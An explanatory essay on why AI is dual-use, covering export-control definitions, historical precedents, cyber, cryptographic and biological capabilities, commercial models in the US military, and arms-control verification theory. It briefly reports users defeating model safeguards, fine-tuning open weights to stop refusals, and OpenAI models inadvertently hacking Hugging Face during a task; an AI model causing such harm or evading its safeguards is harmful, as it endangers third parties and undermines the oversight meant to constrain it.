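# Dual-Use AI: Why Civilian and Military Uses Are Hard to Separate, and How Leading Nations Could Combine Caution with Shared Benefits

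## What does it mean to call AI dual-use?

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Nuclear fission is used in power stations and bombs, and satellite navigation guides delivery vans and missiles. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do tasks for which people normally need intelligence, is also dual-use. An AI system that helps a company repair its software can also help an army break into someone else's. A government that restricts the military use therefore tends to restrict the civilian use too. This problem is greatest for the United States and China, whose developers make the most capable systems and whose armed forces prepare for conflict with each other.

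### One word, two senses

The civilian-and-military sense of "dual-use" comes from export controls, the laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* summarises European law, which applies the term to any item, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the Export Administration Regulations), is slightly broader because it adds terrorism and weapons of mass destruction to the military side. Neither definition depends on whether the military use is bad.

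The wider sense developed in biology, where "dual-use" describes work that could do good or harm, whoever does it. The World Health Organization defines "dual-use research of concern" as research that aims at a clear benefit but could easily be misapplied to do harm (quoted in Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2026, *Creative Uses of IT*). *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) traces concern about such research to the 1970s, when biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States then turned the discussion towards bioterrorism.

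Much writing on AI safety follows the biologists' usage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines dual-use science by its potential for benefit and misuse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the label "dual-use foundation models" for systems that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The order's examples, which *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) reproduces, include making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful cyberattacks.

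These senses overlap, but some ordinary uses of AI fit only one of them. A swindler who has a chatbot write fraudulent emails is using AI for harm, but not for a military purpose. If an army doctor has the same chatbot draw up a vaccination schedule, the use is military, but hardly anyone would call it harmful. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) adopts the wider sense but cautions that military use is not automatically misuse. The distinction also matters in diplomacy, because two governments could easily agree that AI should not help terrorists make biological weapons without agreeing on anything about what it should do for their own armies.

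The wider sense also has no obvious limit, since almost any tool can be used to hurt someone. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* raises this problem and suggests reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. From here on, "dual-use" on its own means having both civilian and military uses.

### Fertiliser and explosives

Sources disagree about where the term "dual use" came from. Righetti and Boulanin credit the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of the US Congress, with coining it in the 1990s, but the term is older than that. The National Academies' *Glossary* of export-control terms defines "dual use" as having both military and commercial applications. The *Glossary* cites a 1985 statute and lists East Germany among the countries barred from Western technology, so it must date from the second half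 of the 1980s or just after. It also describes a standing list of dual-use goods at CoCom, the committee through which the United States and fifteen other countries restricted exports to communist states. MIT's *Dual-Use Readiness Model* traces the term further back, to nuclear materials after the Second World War.

The earlier date at least fits the history of concern about dual-use technology. Harris, Acton and Lin, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, describe efforts to contain nuclear technology from 1945, biology from the late 1960s and, most recently, information technology. The boundary between civilian and military items was never clear either. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes dual-use items as those "not inherently military in character", and reports a continuing dispute over how to tell them from munitions.

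Dual-use technology is older than the term, and synthetic ammonia is the standard early example. Crops need nitrogen in a form they can absorb. Nineteenth-century Europe imported it from South America as guano and sodium nitrate, but the best guano was gone by 1880 and people doubted that the nitrate would last (Travis, 2015, *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I*). In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber devised an apparatus that made ammonia directly from nitrogen and hydrogen at high temperature and very high pressure. Carl Bosch, an industrial chemist at BASF, had turned it into a factory process for fertiliser by September 1913.

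War broke out less than a year later, and the process was first applied on a large scale to make explosives for the German army. The chemistry made the switch straightforward. Factories passed ammonia over a platinum gauze to oxidise it into nitric acid, which turns ordinary organic compounds into TNT. The ammonia is the same whatever its use, so an observer of Haber's reaction could not have told what the product was for. Travis warns against giving this process all the credit or blame, since Germany had other important wartime sources of nitrogen, including a rival method based on calcium cyanamide.

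*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* sums up the result as billions of people fed and millions killed in armed conflicts. It also attributes two motives to Haber, the demand for food and the demand for explosives, though he mentioned only the first in his Nobel lecture. It is hard to see what rule could have kept the food and prevented the deaths. Banning the process would have reduced harvests as well as the supply of shells, and enforcing a ban on military use alone would have required tracking the ammonia after it left the plant.

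### What a frontier model is, and who gets to hold it

Most of the present argument concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The same model can draft contracts, write computer programs, translate, and answer questions about chemistry. Because that highest level keeps rising, a model that counts as frontier one year may be unremarkable the next.

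*Double-edged tech*, a briefing on advanced AI from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, lists data, algorithms and compute as the three ingredients of such a model. Compute is computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A model begins as an enormous set of more or less random numbers. The training algorithm gives it a stretch of text from the data, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and slightly adjusts each number to reduce that error. The chips repeat this an immense number of times. The final numbers are the model weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Developers then train the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples so that, for instance, it follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests.

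Some ingredients of AI are harder to control than others. Data, algorithms and finished models are intangible, and the Centre for Future Generations considers them easy to share and hard to control. Chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured, shipped and installed. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them in a large, power-hungry data centre, whereas the briefing mentions American universities that have 100 to 300 of a leading type for academic research. However, developers do not need to own chips, because they can rent them from cloud companies.

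A model's weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and modify it. Developers therefore have to decide who gets a copy. A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download has released an open-weight model. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights, and people send requests to a service it controls and receive answers. This lets the developer monitor use, refuse requests, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. A developer that releases the weights loses these controls over downloaded copies and cannot recall them, and a user with modest resources can train the model to stop refusing requests.

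The choice is contested because openness has real advantages. Righetti and Boulanin, writing about robotics, say that it speeds up research, helps make results reproducible and lowers barriers for newcomers, and that closing research off indiscriminately would be very damaging. They prefer to treat openness as a continuum. A developer can release a model in stages and watch for misuse, admit only trusted users, or publish a version with reduced abilities. But they note that the American and Chinese militaries have both reportedly used Llama, an open-weight model family from the US company Meta.

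Structured access does not guarantee that a model will stay out of military use. The Centre for Future Generations warns that hackers can steal a model's weights and that users find ways around its safeguards. More importantly for dual use, structured access lets the developer choose its customers, and these can include armed forces.

### Why AI is not like a centrifuge

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it spreads across most of the economy and keeps improving, as electricity did. AI fits this description well enough that some scholars doubt whether "dual-use" is the right label for it. Riebe and colleagues report an argument by Lin (2016) that information technology should not count as dual-use in the way that physics, biology and chemistry do, because information and communication have no specific use and are not directly harmful. The point about harm is fair, since a language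 model does not kill people in the way that nerve gas does. But the export-control definition requires only that a thing have both civilian and military uses, and a technology that serves nearly every purpose will serve military ones too. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) calls AI dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is".

Export officials are more used to objects like the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Light enrichment produces reactor fuel, and further enrichment produces material for a bomb. The centrifuge is clearly dual-use, but it does only one thing, it is difficult to build, and a country has to obtain every unit it uses.

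A trained model costs almost nothing to copy. Brundage and colleagues describe AI systems as commonly "scalable", meaning that more computing power or more copies will get more of the same task done. Their example is a facial recognition system that, once trained, can monitor many camera feeds for far less than the cost of human analysts. They also observed in 2018 that other researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. A model's weights, the most valuable part of the technology, can cross a border without passing through customs. Running the copies still takes chips, so a state with large data centres keeps some of its advantage even if the weights leak.

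A model is also easy to adapt. A tractor factory needs new machinery to make tanks, but a developer can often move a model to a new field with further training or just different instructions. Brundage and colleagues point out that a drone that delivers parcels and one that delivers explosives need not differ much in their abilities. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) opens with an AI model for drug discovery that suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours, an example of dual-use in the wider sense as well as the military one. Someone would still have had to make the substances, which existing controls on chemical weapons are meant to prevent, but the episode shows how little separated the model's medical use from a harmful one.

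AI also differs from earlier dual-use technology in who builds it. Governments paid for much of the classic dual-use technology, and civilians got it later. The Ploughshares Monitor, a Canadian disarmament magazine, gives satellite navigation as an example and finds that AI has mostly moved in the other direction, from civilian to military use. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, likewise writes that commercial industry mainly funds and advances AI for civilian applications, and that the US Department of Defense is far behind in using it. This trend predates AI, as *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty* associates the erosion of the boundary between civil and military technologies with the end of the Cold War. As a result, armies buy AI products they did not design, and governments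 try to restrain firms whose main business is peaceful.

Technologies developed for civilian use can also become military ones. Bowne surveyed and interviewed people who make business decisions at AI firms and found that they regarded the Department as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. However, according to the Ploughshares Monitor, experts disagree about how easily armed forces can adapt civilian technologies, and a system not designed for combat may behave unpredictably in it.

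### The problem for governments

The stakes depend on what the models can do. As of December 2026, the strongest ones work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, singly or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the leading laboratories' own research. The methods for keeping their behaviour within intended limits remain imperfect. The United States leads. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and the leading laboratories hold stronger ones that they have not released. China is second, some months behind, and makes the best open-weight models.

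A government wants to keep AI's most dangerous abilities away from enemies, terrorists and criminals, and to be sure of its own control over the technology. It also wants the medicines, cheaper software and economic growth that come from the same models, and it does not want to fall behind. Riebe and colleagues connect dual-use technology to what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, others feel threatened and arm in response, and all end up less safe. With AI, a rival can cause alarm without arming, because a better model for its hospitals and factories may also be a better model for its army. Strict limits would reduce the danger but also give up some of the civilian gains, and a state that adopted them alone would risk letting its rival pull ahead. The United States and China each have reason to want caution, provided that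 the other is cautious too.

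## How does one AI capability serve both civilian and military ends?

Civilian and military AI overlap before anyone decides what a model is for. A developer building a model for hospitals and one building a model for an air force buy the same kinds of chips, start from much the same published methods and compete for the same engineers. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, recount researchers' finding that a general-purpose model improves fairly predictably as its size, training data and compute increase. None of this depends on the customer. When a company spends heavily to make its model better at office work, the model also becomes more useful to a military headquarters, where the work is largely office work.

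The skills carry over too, because much of what armed forces do has a close civilian counterpart.

| Skill | Civilian use | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Repairing a bank's website | Breaking into an enemy's network |
| Recognising objects in images | Spotting faulty parts on a production line | Picking out vehicles in drone footage |
| Planning | Routing parcels | Moving fuel and ammunition |
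| Summarising text | Condensing court filings | Condensing intelligence reports |

The remaining step is to adapt the general skill to a particular purpose, which often takes little work. New instructions may be enough. If the model lacks the necessary facts, engineers can connect it to a new source of data, such as a collection of intelligence reports, so that it retrieves the relevant ones before answering. Further training takes more work, but it usually requires only a small fraction of the compute used to train the original model.

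Gupta and Reddie give an example of this last route. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, was made to train an object detector to find radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. Object detectors are ordinary commercial tools that pick things out in pictures, and this one is military because of the pictures chosen to train it.

### Finding flaws in software

The overlap is closest in computer security. A software flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its programmers did not intend, such as hand over a password file. A person or a model finds one by reading the code and looking for a gap between what the programmer assumed and what the program will accept. Once the flaw is found, a defender can repair it, or an attacker can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it.

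Even at that stage, the two jobs overlap. Defenders also write exploits, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real and helps them judge how urgently it needs fixing. Attackers study published fixes to learn where the flaws were, then target anyone who has been slow to install them.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Giving defenders a head start makes sense only if attackers could have used the same model.

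The size of the leap is less clear. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This result is awkward for defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can repair it, because the better-supported gain was in exploitation, the skill attackers need most. Glasswing's members could also use that skill to decide which repairs to make first.

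By late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of the signatories were building the models that made the warning necessary. The letter followed several breaches, including one in July in which OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

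Developers have responded by restricting access. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned a broad release but would at first limit the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). No developer can reliably remove a model's ability to attack while keeping its ability to defend, so in practice developers decide whom to trust with both.

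### Making and breaking codes

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, faces a similar difficulty. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but if the primes are large enough, recovering them from the product takes too long to be practical for an eavesdropper. Nobody has proved that this problem is hard, but cryptographers trust it because capable people have worked on it for decades without finding a fast solution.

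Cryptographers therefore test a code partly by trying to break it. Trying to break codes is also a large part of intelligence agencies' work. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Department of Defense, breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones.

AI began to contribute publicly to this work in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because the internet is replacing its older codes and AI can test the new ones before everybody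 depends on them. His optimism depended on AI not defeating all the hard problems at once.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

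The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also promised more safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that these weaknesses are separate from a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that Anthropic announced the same week, which independent cryptographers considered impractical.

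Accounts differ on whether the government also asked for a pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to stop this line of work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. It also reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Two days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The joint statement does not mention a pause, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

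Both the fear and the argument are reasonable. Finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the code, but whoever steals the finding may be able to read what the code protects, including old messages if a spy agency has stored encrypted copies. Goldwasser's argument is strongest when a replacement already exists, as it does here, and would be harder to make for a weakness that nobody knew how to repair.

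The episode also made military and civilian institutions harder to separate. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to do this work. If so, the US government depends on a military code-breaking agency to judge whether some civilian products are safe.

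### Chemistry and biology

In chemistry and biology, the broader sense of "dual-use", having both beneficial and harmful uses, matters more than the military one. International treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, and much of the concern about AI is that it could help terrorists or other small groups.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* describes the 2022 experiment mentioned earlier. Urbina and colleagues had a model that proposed new molecules as possible medicines and normally penalized those likely to be toxic. For a conference on the security implications of new science, they changed the model to reward toxicity instead, which took almost no effort. The molecules it then proposed included known chemical warfare agents.

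That model was small and specialised, but researchers have more recently studied how much a general-purpose model can help someone without training, and the results of written tests are worrying. For *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues wrote questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access answered about 22 per cent correctly in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 per cent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop weapons.

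Laboratory evidence has been less alarming. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with language models or with the internet alone. They had eight weeks to attempt tasks relevant to work with viruses. About 5 per cent of those with models completed the core sequence, against about 7 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

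The two studies measured different things, since a model can know the answer to a laboratory problem while the person using it lacks the manual skill to carry it out. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much stronger, so its results do not establish how much help a novice would get now. It is also not easy to keep the useful knowledge and remove the rest, because a model that could not answer the virologists' questions would be of little use to virologists.

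### Commercial models in the armed forces

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense hired four commercial developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The news site The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts worth up to $200 million each, under which AI companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from "warfighting" and automated decision-making to logistics and military intelligence. The Pentagon now runs tools based on those prototypes on its classified networks. It also expected the companies to influence how the armed forces used their technology, so it was paying for their expertise as well as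 their models.

There had been similar arrangements before. Project Maven, which the Department started in 2017, used image recognition to help analysts find vehicles and people faster in drone footage. Google worked on the project but let its contract lapse because of employee protests. In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

A drone's onboard software is usually much smaller than a frontier model. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's armed forces use models roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. The models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer about one-fourteenth as powerful as the company's H200 data-centre chip. Nvidia sells the Jetson for products such as robots and smart cameras. These drones share methods and suppliers with civilian AI, but they don't need a frontier model.

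Chinese military use of AI is easiest to trace when it involves open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had further trained an early version of Meta's Llama on military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use but could not prevent it. Days after the report, Meta made Llama available to US defence agencies.

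Chinese developers have since produced strong open-weight models. In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (October 2025), Reuters found a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies in 2025 that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Tenders and research papers are evidence of what an army wants, which may be far more advanced than what it has working.

### Who sets the limits

Developers' own terms matter because the law often does not regulate military AI. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). In the United States, a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense has tested how far a supplier can limit the use of its AI by contract.

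Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the account of the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

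Meanwhile, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the company's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

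Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to want similar limits on military use of their AI, but they disagreed about who should set them. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic sought explicit bans that would hold even if the government considered a use legal. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", so much of what is allowed depends on existing law and Pentagon policy.

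But the law has gaps. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that US authorities may lawfully buy personal information from data brokers. If they used AI to analyse enough of it, they could conduct mass surveillance without breaking any law. OpenAI says it will also enforce its limits through technical systems. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he had no confidence in the contract's language, though Anthropic partly funds the political group he co-founded.

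Developers also limit how models can be used by training them to refuse some requests, and this limit too was subject to negotiation. In September The Intercept (2026) published documents in which the Department asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract did not contain it. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whichever account is right, the Department treated refusal as a product feature that a large enough customer could ask to have reduced.

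Anthropic went to court twice because the Department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the Department had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Writing on 20 November, Morse expected the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

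The armed forces had moved 90 per cent of their classified AI work off Anthropic's models by 10 September, without waiting for the outcome, Constantin reports. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, found that officials expected to finish within weeks. Anthropic kept its principles but lost the work, and competitors with similar models remained available to the Department. As long as comparable models are on sale elsewhere or free to download, a single developer's limits affect its own involvement much more than they affect what an army can do.

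### What remains distinctly military

The switch away from Claude took about half a year, whereas an ordinary user can change chatbots in a minute. The difference gives a rough idea of how much work it takes to put a model into military use. Engineers have to install it on isolated networks, get security approval, connect it to the right databases and rebuild the tools that staff use with it.

Some of the data is also military, such as an agency's intercepted messages or a navy's recordings of foreign submarines. Armed forces collect such material over decades and guard it closely. A commercial model may have been trained on a great deal of published military history, but not on this material. Vincent's report describes early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. A rival that obtained the original commercial model would still lack any classified data used in the tuning.

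Weapons have additional requirements. A model that guides a drone has to run on a small, low-power computer, work with the flight controls and keep operating when the enemy jams the radio link. It also has to handle camouflage and decoys meant to fool it, which a model inspecting factory parts rarely encounters. Developers can only find out whether it copes by testing it on ranges and, eventually, in combat. Ukraine has years of this experience, which other countries can't get by downloading a model.

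The amount of this extra work depends on the use. An autonomous weapon needs nearly all of it, whereas an intelligence summary mainly needs secure computers and access to the documents. A cyber operation needs less physical equipment than a weapon because a working exploit is already software, but someone still has to choose a target, get into the network and avoid detection.

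## Why is it hard to limit military AI without limiting civilian AI?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit military AI but not civilian AI. Each would want to check that the other was complying, but inspections inevitably reveal more than compliance, and inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to plan an attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises the work of Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider this trade-off a primary cause of failed arms treaties.

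Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains why the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets is much worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, including the rockets and warships that states have limited by treaty, so being dual-use does little by itself to explain the difference. They argue that two properties matter. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, a state needs more inspection to detect cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, each inspection reveals more secrets.

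### What inspectors need to see, and what else they learn

Four attributes determine how easily states can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. The most obvious is physical form. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a microbe looks the same whether a laboratory wants it for a vaccine or a weapon. The second is the development path, because some military products need their own equipment and methods, while others share a production line with civilian goods. The third is deployment, which can separate uses even when the technology is the same. In the 1970s, for example, the superpowers launched civilian rockets from pads above ground but kept military missiles in underground silos. The fourth is how quickly a state could convert a civilian product into a military one, since a slow conversion gives other states time to notice.

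Integration depends on how widely a technology can be used and on its marginal cost, the cost of making and using one more unit, because cheap technologies spread. Nuclear technology has low integration because it is expensive and has only a few important uses, mostly isolated from everything else. Small drones are cheap and useful almost everywhere, so their integration is high.

A hypothetical ban on armed drones shows why integration matters. To check that a civilian factory was not secretly making them, foreign inspectors would have to go inside, where they might learn how many drones the country could build in wartime, spot weaknesses that its other military drones share, and pick up trade secrets about power systems. By contrast, inspectors visiting a nuclear power station can learn something about a country's ability to make a bomb but very little about the rest of its armed forces.

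Vaynman and Volpe combine the two properties into a table of four situations, one of which they call the "dead zone".

| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects, because checking is easy and reveals little (long-range missiles since 1970) | Modest prospects, because states need close inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear technology) |
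| **Many uses** | Modest prospects, because inspections reveal a lot but states can often do without them (warships) | Dead zone, because states need close inspections and cannot tolerate them (cyber weapons) |

### The record of 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with in the modern era. Some changed character over time, so the data cover 29 episodes. Satellites, for instance, count once for the years before 1970 and again for the years after.

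The pattern fits the table. Both episodes in the most favourable cell, where uses were few and distinguishable, produced agreements. So did all 16 involving technologies with distinguishable but widespread uses, although victors imposed three of those agreements on defeated countries. Where uses were few but hard to tell apart, three of six episodes led to agreements. In the dead zone, where uses were widespread and hard to tell apart, only one of five did, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for checking compliance.

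Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory. That figure deserves some caution because they scored the technologies themselves, knowing how the negotiations had turned out. One of the dead-zone cases they count as support is the motor vehicle, which armies and rebels turn into a weapon by bolting a machine gun to a pickup truck. No state seems to have tried to limit pickup trucks, so the absence of a treaty is weak evidence for the theory. Without motor vehicles, the dead zone contains three clear failures of arms control: cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and satellites since 1970.

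Better evidence comes from technologies that changed in how easily their military and civilian uses could be separated while the same two rivals were negotiating. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. American intelligence could now tell them apart, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit long-range missiles. Better spy satellites also helped, but a 1971 intelligence estimate emphasized the physical differences between the rockets.

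### Satellites and battleships

The superpowers did manage to limit one military use of satellites. In 1967 they signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but doesn't provide for any inspections. American officials thought their own intelligence would be enough to detect cheating. Neither side had much reason to cheat, either, because missiles on the ground could deliver a warhead better and more cheaply, as the case study in Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix explains.

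During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock with one another. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. Space technology also became more widely used, as armed forces came to rely on satellites for targeting and navigation as well as for watching nuclear missiles, and companies began to sell satellite services.

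In 1978 the Carter administration tried to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to confirm that the Shuttle was harmless. The Americans also suspected the Soviets of hiding weapons on satellites. The two governments signed a treaty on missiles in June 1979, but the anti-satellite talks stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured relations that December.

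Further attempts in the early and late 1980s also failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration raised both problems the theory describes in a report to Congress. It said that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that inspections might disclose information and so "create an unacceptable risk".

A competing explanation is that the United States wanted anti-satellite weapons. Bateman (2020), in *America Can Protect Its Satellites Without Kinetic Space Weapons*, recounts that President Ford ordered a system for destroying the Soviet radar satellites that helped target NATO's ships, and that Carter authorised tests. A ban would have meant giving up something the United States valued. But Bateman too considers verification the main obstacle to limits on such weapons. The two explanations are compatible, because a government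 that partly wants a weapon will not accept much risk to get rid of it.

Warships were easier to limit. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 capped the total tonnage of each great power's battleships and aircraft carriers, and limited the size and design of smaller warships. Ships have at least as many uses as satellites, yet these treaties needed no inspectors, because warships took years to build, often in plain sight, and intelligence services could recognise them by their guns and armour. A navy could disguise a warship as a merchant ship only by making it less effective in battle. The rivalry continued, however, as the powers then raced to build heavy cruisers up to the permitted limits.

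Inspecting civilian industry is much harder, as the Allies found in Germany after the First World War. The Versailles treaty restricted arms manufacture, but many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. Inspectors had orders to distinguish machinery for general use from machinery for weapons, but often couldn't. One firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors had to keep returning, sometimes unannounced, and Germany put up with them because it had lost the war, which is not the situation of the United States or China.

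### Scoring an AI data centre

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and predict that efforts to control it "will face insurmountable challenges". They expect any signs of military use to be hidden in a system's code, and they expect states to refuse to show that code to a rival because the same methods will be used across so much of their armed forces and industry.

Their code book lists the questions to ask about each attribute, so readers can check this judgement against an example. A large data centre for training AI models would score roughly as follows.

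| Attribute | What an inspector would find | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Physical form | A huge building, but with the same chips, cooling and power supply whoever the customer is | Hard to tell apart |
| Development path | The same chip suppliers and much the same training methods | Hard to tell apart |
| Deployment | Perhaps guards or an isolated network, but one site can serve both kinds of customer | Mostly hard to tell apart |
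| Conversion speed | Operators can change the job by loading different software and data | Hard to tell apart |
| Range of uses | Most of the civilian economy, and military work from logistics to hacking | Many uses |
| Marginal cost | Very high for a new site, but low for one more task at an existing site | Mixed |

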